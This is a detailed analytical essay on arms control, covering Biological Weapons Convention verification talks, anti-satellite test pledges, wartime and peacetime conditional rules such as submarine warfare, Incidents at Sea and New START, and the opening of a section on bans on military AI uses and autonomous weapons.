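Foreign governments said little about the revelations of secret US research. In *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, one European official told Arms Control Today that the revelations would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate defence. Russia now makes that claim about the entire Soviet programme. The current director of the institute Ovchinnikov once led has praised him for convincing Soviet leaders that they needed "biosecurity programs".

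### The protocol and the talks since

In the 1990s the treaty's members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen it, partly by adding ways to check compliance. The United States rejected the draft in the summer of 2001, a few weeks before the newspaper reports, and the negotiations stopped. American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

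Both objections had some force. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. He adds that these disputes were harder to resolve because weapons work and ordinary industry can use the same equipment. The secret projects may have mattered too. The Times of London reported that signing would have required the United States to reveal whether and where it was doing defensive germ research. It is plausible that this influenced the decision, but the Bush administration was also turning away from the Kyoto climate treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that year, so it may have needed no special reason to refuse.

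It is unclear how much the protocol would have achieved. Russia promised in 1992 to open its military laboratories and then kept them shut. A standing inspectorate would at least have made such refusals harder to hide in negotiations among three governments, although outsiders might have misread a refusal, as they did in Iraq.

The members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on compliance, scientific advice and other ways to strengthen the treaty. The group, which works by consensus, failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to Guthrie, who follows the talks for non-governmental groups. It met twice more by August 2026.

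CBW Events' daily account of the August session, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), shows how modest the goal has become. Delegates were negotiating over a body that would discuss verification, and the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding". In recent sessions, Russia and Iran had objected to the general direction of the talks. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, but any of them can withdraw their agreement if the whole report fails. The remaining disputes include some of the oldest, such as whether countries may refuse to export biological equipment to one another. The Italian ambassador, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

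The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, when it had five days to finish its work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a message to delegates that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, while AI and biotechnology are making biological weapons easier to obtain (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). All the treaty's members are due to consider the group's work at a conference in 2027.

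### How much credit does the treaty deserve?

Guthrie, who wants a stronger treaty, still sees an "underlying success", because biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and he gives the treaty a major part of the credit. No government now openly runs a biological weapons programme or claims a right to one. In 1938, by contrast, the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that his country was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against an enemy that used them first. Today even Russia, in defending the Soviet programme, says that it complied with the treaty.

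But the stigma is older than the treaty. Voroshilov's colleagues thought his speech was a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist countries had such weapons. The Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of germs in war. The treaty mainly added a ban on the stockpiles that states had kept in case another state broke that rule.

Many countries probably had little interest in biological weapons in the first place. Germs act slowly and may infect the side that releases them, and the major powers had nuclear weapons. The ban on blinding lasers has the same selection problem, but it is less severe here because the Soviet General Staff thought biological weapons valuable enough to justify a vast programme.

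The treaty probably had the most effect on undecided states. They gave up little by joining, since they could keep their vaccine industries and defensive research, and their leaders gained a reason to turn down any general or scientist who proposed a weapons programme. The treaty also gave the United States and Britain a legal basis for confronting Gorbachev in 1990. They could demand that he keep his country's existing promise without offering any weapons of their own in exchange. This pressure did not end the Soviet programme while the Soviet Union lasted, and Yeltsin's admission came when Russia badly needed Western help.

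Nobody knows exactly how many states have broken the ban. Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, built biological weapons in the 1980s, and South Africa ran a smaller secret programme although it was a member. Outsiders learned the details only after a war in Iraq's case and a change of government in South Africa's. The Soviet programme, the largest in history, went on for more than a decade after the treaty took effect before a defector confirmed it, so the absence of known violators today is only moderately reassuring.

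## What have the pledges against destructive anti-satellite tests changed?

The pledges against destructive anti-satellite tests forbid an act that a state can hardly hide, but they let it keep the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, forbids the weapons themselves, which a state can easily hide.

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). A direct-ascent missile is launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and hits a satellite as it passes overhead. Five months earlier, Russia had used one to destroy one of its own old satellites. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American pledge and asked other countries to make the same one. This moratorium is voluntary and involves no inspections.

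### What the promise leaves out

The promise covers only destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles. The United States may still fire a missile at an empty point in space to see whether it would have hit a satellite there. According to Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, Russia tested its missiles this way until November 2021. The promise also leaves out weapons already in orbit, lasers, jammers and cyber attacks. According to Secure World Foundation's *Space Sustainability and Policy*, a briefing for American officials, the United States may go on developing the missiles and could even fire them in a war.

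The United States also gave up little by making the promise. Panda and Silverstein write that it mostly put into words American practice since 2008, when the United States last shot down a satellite. It used a missile-defence interceptor, and it still has interceptors that could do the same, which Brett (2026), in *US Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet*, calls a latent capability.

### Thousands of pieces

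The worst of these tests was in January 2007, when China destroyed one of its own weather satellites 865 kilometres up. Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) puts the result at 3,536 pieces of debris larger than ten centimetres, about the smallest size that trackers can follow. More than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. Russia's test in 2021 made more than 1,800 trackable pieces, and the following June the International Space Station had to move to avoid some of them.

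When a satellite is destroyed at low altitude, its debris usually falls back to Earth sooner. India destroyed one at low altitude in 2019, creating hundreds of fragments, but only one trackable piece was left in orbit three years later.

Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. An earlier edition counted more than 3,400 in orbit, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. The number is falling because old pieces burn up in the atmosphere and nobody has created a large new debris cloud. This decline is the clearest benefit of the pause in testing, whatever caused the pause.

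### Who voted for the pledge, and who made it

In December 2022 the United States asked all countries to make the same promise through a UN General Assembly resolution, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022). It passed with 155 votes in favour, 9 against and 9 abstentions. Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites, the United States voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

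A vote for the resolution did not commit a country to anything. By January 2025, Secure World Foundation had counted 37 countries besides the United States that had made the pledge themselves, including all 27 members of the European Union. More than a hundred governments had therefore voted for the resolution without making the pledge. A South Korean diplomat, quoted by SpaceNews (2023), said that some of these governments needed time to review what the pledge would mean at home.

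Russia and China wanted a different rule. For decades they have promoted a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, which they say the United States intends to do, according to Breaking Defense's *UN committee endorses US call for moratorium on destructive ASAT missile tests* (2022). Explaining his vote against a related British proposal, the Russian delegate said that Western states were steering the UN away from preventing an arms race and towards "secondary, less relevant topics", and that they wanted rules that favoured themselves, according to the record of the UN General Assembly (2022) committee that first approved the American text.

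The United States, for its part, objected that nobody could verify the Russian and Chinese treaty. Panda and Silverstein add that Russia and China refuse to count missiles fired from the ground as space weapons. Each side was thus proposing a rule that would mainly restrict the other. The treaty would have kept American interceptors out of orbit while letting Russia and China keep their ground-launched missiles. The United States could have kept its interceptors under its own pledge, which would have stopped the kind of test that Russia had just carried out.

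Russian and Chinese suspicion looks better founded now than in 2022, because in 2025 the United States announced a missile-defence system, later named Golden Dome, that is meant to include interceptors in orbit.

India's delegate told the committee that debris was a matter for the existing convention on liability for damage by space objects. She also said that the resolution did not address an arms race, and that addressing one would require a binding treaty that states could verify. India may also have wanted to keep the option of another test, since it had carried out only one, but she did not say so.

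Smaller countries made some of the sharpest criticisms. Cuba voted against the text, complaining that it had no legal force and discouraged only tests that create debris. Sri Lanka abstained, partly because the text did not mention research, production or use. Israel voted in favour but rejected any reference to a binding treaty, arguing that space technology changes too quickly, so a stricter text might have won Cuba's vote but lost Israel's.

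### A breach that anyone can see

When Russia destroyed one of its satellites on 15 November 2021, the British tracking company Seradata identified the satellite, the launch site and the approximate launch time. The US State Department confirmed the test the same day, according to Cranny-Evans's *Russia tests DA-ASAT missile*. The American military then tracked the debris and offered warnings to every country with satellites, including Russia and China. The Russian foreign ministry said the debris threatened nobody.

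Maryse Ducharme, a Canadian defence official, said Canada joined partly because a destructive test "is simple to recognize. It is easy to attribute." States can detect a test without visiting a missile base, so the trade-off between transparency and security that ruined many earlier negotiations hardly comes up. A state will almost certainly know if another breaks the rule, and is very unlikely to accuse one that hasn't.

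States can still dispute the purpose of an interception. When the United States shot down a failed spy satellite in 2008, it publicly described this as a limited operation. Another country could say that it was removing a dangerous satellite rather than testing a weapon, and observers could not tell from the debris whether this was true.

When A sees no debris, it learns only that B has not blown up a satellite, not how many missiles B has that could do so.

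### The contest that continued

States still have anti-satellite missiles. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, updated in July 2026, says China has an operational system for attacking satellites in low orbits, developed from the weapon it tested in 2007. The Space Force has an interest in stressing the threat, but Secure World Foundation, which relies on public sources, also cites reports that China may have a new interceptor. Samson (2026), in *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet*, says it is uncertain how widely Russia will deploy its missile, Nudol.

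Meanwhile, Secure World Foundation's 2026 assessment of 13 countries finds that armed forces in current wars are using only non-destructive methods against satellites, which leave no debris. The best known are jamming, which drowns out a satellite's signal, and spoofing, which replaces it with a false one. In January 2026, Iran spoofed the navigation signals that Starlink terminals rely on and briefly cut off many Iranians' internet access, Samson said at the CSIS panel *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026). The panel also cited a count of 161 space-related cyber operations in the Russia-Ukraine war from 2022 to 2025.

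Satellites are becoming more threatening. In May 2026 Russia used a lot of fuel to move four military satellites close to a commercial radar satellite that supplies Ukraine with images. The Space Force also says Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which could endanger all satellites. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bans nuclear weapons in orbit. That ban covers something far more dangerous than a missile test, but other countries would have trouble telling from the ground whether a satellite was carrying a nuclear weapon.

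There is little evidence that the pledge pushed countries from missiles to other methods. Russia and China never made the pledge, so it gave them no new reason to look for a way round it. According to the Space Force, Russia put its first two probable prototypes of orbital weapons into space in 2017 and 2019, well before the pledge. Jamming has spread mainly because it works. It can stop a drone or a guided bomb without destroying the satellite. Clayton Swope of CSIS, an American think tank, argued at the panel that governments are also less inhibited than they were in the Cold War, when they worried that interfering with a satellite would look like the start of a nuclear attack. In his view, they have since found that they can do it without much consequence.

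The United States wrote the pledge and may be the country most likely to exploit a gap in it. The pledge covers only direct-ascent missiles. A Golden Dome interceptor fired from orbit would not be one, but a test that destroyed a target in orbit could still create debris. Swope expected American officials to say that such a test did not violate the pledge. Samson said it would respect the letter of the pledge but not the spirit. The 1899 agreement on poison gas had a similar loophole. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* suggests closing the gap by covering every test that creates debris, wherever the weapon is launched from.

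### Did the pledge stop the tests?

No country is known to have destroyed a satellite since November 2021, but this is weak evidence that the pledges prevented tests. Four countries each shot down one satellite between 2007 and 2021, roughly one every four years. If tests had continued at random at that rate, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of no test in the four years after the American pledge. Before any pledge existed, eleven years passed between the American interception in 2008 and the Indian one in 2019.

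The pledge is also a poor explanation because, of the countries that made it, only the United States had ever destroyed a satellite, and it had already stopped. The pledge may have done more to discourage countries that had not yet tried. Panda and Silverstein named France, Israel and Japan as allies with the technology or expertise to develop such a weapon quickly. France and Japan have since made the pledge, though there is no sign that either was about to test.

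Another possibility is that the countries with these weapons no longer needed to prove that they work. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a destructive test adds little, because rivals already know what each other's missile defences can do. A satellite is an easier target than an incoming warhead because it follows a predictable path and usually carries no decoys, so a country that practises against missiles and runs simulations can be fairly confident of hitting one. This fits the American position, but Russia must have expected to gain something when it destroyed a satellite in 2021, after years of flight tests that made no debris.

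Fear of debris is the explanation that best fits China's behaviour. According to Samson's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (2026), China continued to test after 2007 but without destroying satellites. This change came long before any country had made a pledge. International criticism in 2007 may have contributed, but China also has more to lose from debris each year. It had 1,506 payloads in orbit by mid-2026, and debris recently damaged the window of one of its crewed spacecraft, forcing it to launch an uncrewed replacement in a hurry.

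This restraint is weaker in a country that depends less on space. Russia made only 17 launches in 2025, and Swope worries that it might be willing to "wreck space for everyone". If he is right, the pledge is least likely to restrain Russia, the country most likely to test. The 155 votes for the resolution make another test more politically damaging, but Russia's war in Ukraine was already doing it severe political damage when it voted against the resolution.

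Countries have probably paused these tests mostly because of the debris they create and because they have already proven they can destroy satellites. The pledge probably explains a small part of the pause. It would be better tested if a country badly wanted to break its own pledge, which may happen with Golden Dome.

### Banning what can be seen

Governments could have chosen several other limits. The table shows what each one would require of them. Its entries are partly inferred from how the weapons work.

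| Rule | What outsiders could see | What the rule would miss, or cost |
|---|---|---|
| No destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles | The debris | Misses the missiles themselves, orbital weapons and jamming |
| No tests that make debris, by any weapon | The debris | Misses the same weapons, but covers tests of interceptors in orbit |
| No anti-satellite tests at all, even against simulated targets | The launch, though not always its purpose | Could restrict tests of missile defences |
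| No missiles able to hit a satellite | Very little without inspections | Would cost states many of their missile defences |
| No weapons in orbit | How a satellite moves, but not always what it carries | Misses missiles on the ground and jammers |

Rules that would remove more of the danger are harder to check, mainly because what they would ban looks like something states want to keep. Anti-satellite missiles and missile-defence interceptors need the same motors, guidance and factories. The Federation of American Scientists gives a rule of thumb that a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres can reach an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres, high enough to reach many satellites. A ban on the capability would therefore have to cover much of missile defence, which the United States is expanding.

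A rule about something visible can also cover too much, as a ban on all small armed drones would. The test pledge, by contrast, was easy to make because it requires states to give up almost nothing they value. But it leaves their rivals with nearly as much to fear as before, since it does little to reassure a state that a rival has not practised on a real satellite.

A test ban can sometimes make a weapon less useful, because a general who has never seen it work may hesitate to rely on it for a surprise attack. That effect is small for anti-satellite weapons, since states can practise against missiles and simulated targets. It might be smaller still for AI, because developers can run many of their tests on a computer, which leaves no debris for others to track.

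Supporters of the pledge saw it as a first step. Richard Buenneke, a State Department official, called the UN resolution an "urgent initial measure" that would support further ones. The European Union hoped its own pledge would lead to a binding agreement, but so far it has not. UN talks on an arms race in space are under way and due to run until 2028, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that governments still disagree about which weapons to regulate, how to verify the rules and where to start.

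## How have conditional and case-by-case rules performed?

Governments that refuse to give up a weapon may still accept limits on its number or use. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to abolish their long-range nuclear missiles, but they capped them from 1972. A cap counts as a conditional rule here because it permits a weapon up to a certain number.

Suppose a ban would remove 80 percent of some danger, but states have only a one-in-ten chance of agreeing on it and keeping it. A looser rule would remove 30 percent and has an even chance of success. On average, the ban removes 8 percent of the danger and the looser rule removes 15 percent. These numbers are invented, but with odds like these, someone who fears a weapon might still prefer the looser rule.

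A conditional rule can also allow uses that make a state feel safe, such as State A's interceptor drones. And a modest rule may lead to a stricter one. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control often builds on earlier success, as the superpowers' missile agreements did.

The record in wartime is much less encouraging.

### Submarines that had to give warning

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines because they could cut off its food supply. France refused because they gave weaker navies a fairly cheap defence. The powers settled for restricting how submarines were used. Their 1922 treaty, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reprints, forbade warships, including submarines, to destroy a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe. The treaty never took effect, but the powers wrote a similar rule into a naval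 treaty in 1930 and reaffirmed it in 1936. *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, lists 53 parties and describes the rule as still in force.

Under this rule, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting everyone aboard in "a place of safety", unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if land or another ship was near and the weather allowed. A 1932 article from the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that an ordinary submarine on the open sea could not offer such a place and was hardly safe for its own crew. Germany had tried to follow similar rules early in the First World War and found that surfacing to give a warning exposed its submarines to attack by even lightly armed merchant ships.

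No one had the job of judging compliance during the war. Each navy drew its own conclusions from survivors and wreckage.

Germany's submarine commander, Karl Dönitz, testified that its prewar orders contained the limits, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*. He was defending himself, but some early conduct supports his account. On the day Britain entered the war, a U-boat sank the liner *Athenia* without warning. The U-boat's captain said he had mistaken it for an armed merchant cruiser. The writer Sanger reports that the same captain then sank two British merchant ships while scrupulously following the rules.

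Britain had merchant ships report the position of any submarine they saw, and on 1 October 1939 the Admiralty announced that it had ordered them to ram U-boats if possible. A ship that followed these instructions was arguably helping to fight the war, so the two sides disagreed about which ships the rule protected. Merchant captains had reason to fear an attack without warning, and a U-boat captain who gave a warning risked losing his boat.

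The Nuremberg tribunal declined to convict Dönitz for attacking armed British merchant ships, but it found that sinking neutral ships in declared war zones broke the 1936 rule, according to the judgment reprinted by the French history site PHDN. The tribunal read the rule strictly: a commander who could not rescue a ship's crew should let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope". But it did not base Dönitz's sentence on these breaches, because the Allies had fought in similar ways. In May 1940 Britain had ordered its forces to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the United States had fought an unrestricted submarine war in the Pacific from its first day in the conflict. American naval lawyers had known that this would break the rule and had prepared justifications, according to Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl*.

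The rule failed, but its failure is weaker evidence against conditional rules in general. A lone submarine in mid-ocean could almost never meet the condition, so for that submarine the rule amounted to a ban on sinking merchant ships. The rule failed because it took away surprise, which gave submarines most of their usefulness. Navies would have had to give up even more under a complete ban.

### Bombs on the wrong city

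The Hague rules of 1907 prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities. The drafters did not foresee how poorly defences would work against bombers, so a city with a few useless guns could count as defended. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany nevertheless tried to spare each other's cities and hit only military targets. Lamberth and Scharre attribute Hitler's restraint to fear of retaliation rather than respect for the law.

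Each side judged the other by where its bombs fell, without knowing where the crews had meant to drop them. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain replied by bombing Berlin, and Hitler then launched the Blitz, the long bombing campaign against London and other British cities.

The restraint was already weakening by then. Germany had bombed Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940, when neither Poland nor the Netherlands could retaliate much, and British aircraft had been attacking industry in the Ruhr since mid-May. The stray raid may only have hastened a collapse that was coming anyway, but it shows how easily a mistake can undermine a rule of this kind.

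Under a rule that permits bombing near cities, the risk of an accidental strike on a city grows with each raid. Suppose each raid has a one-in-200 chance of hitting a city by mistake. After 200 raids, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one has hit a city. If both governments would overlook the first mistake and abandon restraint only after a second, the chance of collapse would fall to about 26 percent. A ban on all bombing would have avoided the problem, but neither air force would have agreed to it. The other remedy is to give both sides a way to tell an accidental strike from a deliberate one.

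### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet navy ships bumped each other and the two navies' aircraft flew mock attacks. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) recounts that in May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes at the carrier USS *Essex*, killing everyone on the plane. The United States had proposed talks two months before the crash, and the navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972.

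The agreement set rules for how crews should behave when they met. A ship watching the other side's vessels had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Ships had to use standard signals and stay clear of carriers launching aircraft. The agreement also had some small categorical bans, such as those on simulated attacks and on shining lights at the bridge of the other side's ships. As the Federation of American Scientists notes, it did not directly affect the size or weaponry of either fleet. It also did not cover submarines shadowing other submarines. The United States insisted on this omission, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

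The Soviet Union had wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the U.S. Navy preferred general standards of conduct and got its way. Moss, a historian at the Naval War College, wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute that the two countries still had not settled the disagreement after 45 years. Russian officers continued to ask for fixed distances, and Moss thought it was perhaps time to adopt them because radar and satellite navigation had made distance easy to measure.

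Each navy judged the other's compliance from what its own crews saw. It sent complaints through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations met once a year to review them. Before the first meeting, in 1973, Vice Admiral Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his team to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets" (Winkler, 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*). The navies could discuss a near-collision without inspecting each other's ships, so the transparency-security trade-off hardly arose.

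Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He took the figures from another author and does not say what counted as an incident. *Incidents at Sea*, the Naval Historical Foundation's review of Winkler's history of the subject, mentions more than 300 reportable incidents involving the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies since 1972. That averages about seven a year up to 2016, so either the number kept falling or Winkler used a stricter definition.

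The agreement may not have been the only reason for the improvement. The two countries signed it in Moscow during a summit between Nixon and Brezhnev that improved relations generally. The Vietnam War, which had brought their navies close together, was also ending for the United States.

Better evidence comes from what happened after complaints. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, its navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped. John Lehman, the navy secretary, said that other Soviet practices had stopped once the Americans raised them at the annual meeting, and that the U.S. Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

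The meetings also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days against the USS *Harlan County*, and two more incidents followed. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, says the Navy considered postponing that year's meeting in protest. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow.

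The rules did not end dangerous behaviour. In 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over an American destroyer in the Baltic, and in 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane.

Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had both wanted free access to the oceans, while the United States and China disagree about what foreign warships may do in waters off a country's coast. Rules for navies also would not have covered the two Chinese cargo ships that blocked an American surveillance vessel in 2009 and tried to snag its cable. His more political objection, that an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's standing, has less to do with whether it would prevent collisions. But his legal point is serious, because rules of conduct are little help when two countries disagree about whether one of them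 should be there at all.

### Counting missiles

The missile treaties went further than the naval agreement because they limited the weapons themselves. SALT I, signed at the same 1972 summit, froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so each country could keep fitting several warheads to one missile. Cameron (2020) points out that while the two governments argued over numbers, they failed to address accuracy, speed and warheads per target. Improvements in these made it easier, at least in theory, for one side to destroy the other's missiles in a first strike. The technological race continued through the 1970s and 1980s.

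The later START treaty, signed in 1991, limited warheads as well as launchers and required detailed inspections. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not, according to Good Authority.

Even these numbers depended on counting conventions. New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry, so fifty bombers with room for 16 weapons each would have added 50 to the total instead of 800. Both governments had accepted this apparent loophole beforehand, so neither could call it cheating.

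The parties checked compliance using satellites, data exchanges and, from START onwards, inspections at each other's bases. From 1972, they also had joint commissions to work through disputes. Egel and Vaynman list several Soviet violations, including a new missile and encrypted test data under SALT II, and a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Neither agreement collapsed because of these violations. Both countries met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

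New START ended for political reasons and because it had an end date. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and in 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to respect the treaty's limits. The treaty allowed one five-year extension, which President Biden had already used (The Moscow Times, 2026). American critics had objected to extending it without conditions. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* criticizes the treaty for leaving out short-range nuclear weapons and some of Russia's new ones.

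In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries observe the treaty's limits for another year. President Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but in January 2026 he told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires", as NTI, an American nuclear security group, records in its fact sheet. The treaty expired on 5 February, leaving the two countries without a treaty limit on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

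Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?*, the Russian foreign minister said a week after New START expired that Russia would respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. But in August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two governments were not discussing the subject.

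On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable for the talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Expiration of US-Russia Agreement Could Trigger Rapid, Dangerous Nuclear Arms Race* estimates that the United States and Russia could now each deploy hundreds more warheads within weeks, because both have spares in storage. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add them faster, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. This breakout would be milder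 than the kind Schelling feared in a disarmed world, because the slower country would still have well over a thousand warheads ready to use.

### War, peace and the number of parties

The table compares the four rules. Its last column is a judgement about the threats that each rule left in place.

| Rule | Setting | What followed a suspected breach | What each side still had to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
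| **Submarine warfare** | War, many states | Reprisals and wider orders to sink ships | Attack without warning, or a merchant ship that rammed |
| **City bombing** | War, mainly two states | Retaliation, soon followed by a full campaign | The other side's entire bomber force |
| **Incidents at Sea** | Peace, two states | A complaint and a meeting | The other side's entire fleet |
| **Missile treaties** | Peace, two states | Talks in a commission, sometimes years of argument | More accurate missiles, and weapons outside the count |

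The two wartime rules failed, while the two peacetime rules worked reasonably well for decades. In the wars that Morrow studied, a violation by one side almost always led to one by the other. By contrast, the peacetime *Harlan County* incidents led to a trip to Moscow. A government at peace can usually wait for an explanation, because it will not lose a battle if waiting turns out to be a mistake. It also expects to deal with the same rival next year, so it has something to lose by overreacting.

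The effect of the number of parties is harder to separate from that of war, because the peacetime rules also had only two parties. The restraint on bombing suggests that war mattered more, since it was mostly an understanding between two governments and still collapsed within a year.

Complicated terms are easier to negotiate among fewer parties. Egel and Vaynman note that two rivals can trade one concession for another, while a rule for many countries has to be a general standard. They are cautious about three-way talks among the United States, Russia and China, since a deal that suits two may be unacceptable to the third.

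China now accounts for much of the difficulty in limiting missiles. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has little reason to accept limits, because it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Trump said in Shenzhen that China responded by asking whether he would give up 2,000 American warheads.

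A cap on weapons is set for a particular balance of forces, so it may no longer suit anyone once a third country grows stronger. A total ban does not become outdated in this way, but it can still fail. In 2019, for example, the United States left the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of breaking it.

Conditional rules are easier to amend, at least when both sides want the change. The first annual meeting under the Incidents at Sea agreement led to a protocol that protected merchant ships from mock attacks, and the missile treaties moved from counting launchers to counting warheads. But neither navy would give way in the dispute over fixed distances, so the rule stayed vague where pilots most needed it to be clear.

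### Fear and accidents

The Incidents at Sea agreement mainly reduced accidents. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, almost 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. The agreement probably also removed one source of fear, simulated attacks, because a captain who sees an aircraft begin an attack run cannot know that it is a rehearsal. But neither navy could conclude from its rival's safer conduct that it needed fewer ships. Lehman, who praised the agreement, was at the same time building the U.S. Navy up towards 600 ships, which gave Soviet admirals good reason for concern.

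In a later essay on arms control, Jervis described inadvertent wars, which states could have avoided without giving up anything they really valued. Such a war can start with a collision, but it can also start with deliberate decisions, if each government arms or strikes because it expects the other to. Rules of conduct do little to prevent wars that start with such decisions.

The rules on submarines and bombing did not reduce fear either. Each government spared the other's cities partly because it feared for its own, so each needed to keep its bombers to deter the other.

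There is a better case that the missile treaties slowed an arms race. Through inspections and shared data, each government learned roughly how many warheads it faced, so it had less need to plan for the worst. The treaties did less to reduce the fear of a first strike, and SALT I may have increased that fear by not counting the multiple warheads that a single missile could carry.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 dealt with that fear more directly. It allowed each country a small number of interceptors at fixed sites and prohibited a nationwide defence. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that supporters of this approach regard an effective missile defence as an offensive capability. A country that could shoot down a weakened retaliation might be tempted to strike first, so its rival would build more missiles to get through. A cap on defences weakens the rival's reason to build those missiles.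 This is still an argument about incentives, and the continuing race in missile technology shows that the treaty did not remove every reason to arm.

A government can sometimes weaken such a reason without any agreement. In August 2026 the Pentagon was planning to put less emphasis on being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), which calls that requirement a key driver of past arms racing. But the same plan would give short-range nuclear weapons a larger role, and it is in tension with the Golden Dome missile defense program. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, so no agreement now limits how many interceptors it can build.

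## Which military uses of AI have states tried to rule out?

No treaty yet bans a particular military use of AI. Governments have spent more than ten years discussing weapons that choose their own targets, and several have promised that only humans will decide to launch nuclear weapons. In cyber operations, governments have tried to protect certain targets, such as power grids, but have mostly not restricted the tools. A ban on any of these uses would slow an arms race only if rivals could tell what it prohibited and it covered something they fear.

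### The Red Cross proposal

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. One ban would cover weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so this ban would mostly spell out what that law means for autonomous weapons.

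The other ban would go further than existing law. It would bar states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC doubts that such weapons could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that armed groups, criminals and police forces would acquire them, although human rights law lets the police use force only as a last resort.

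Autonomous weapons could still legally target objects, but only those that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. They could not target a bus, even while it carried soldiers, because it might be back in civilian use by the time the weapon struck.

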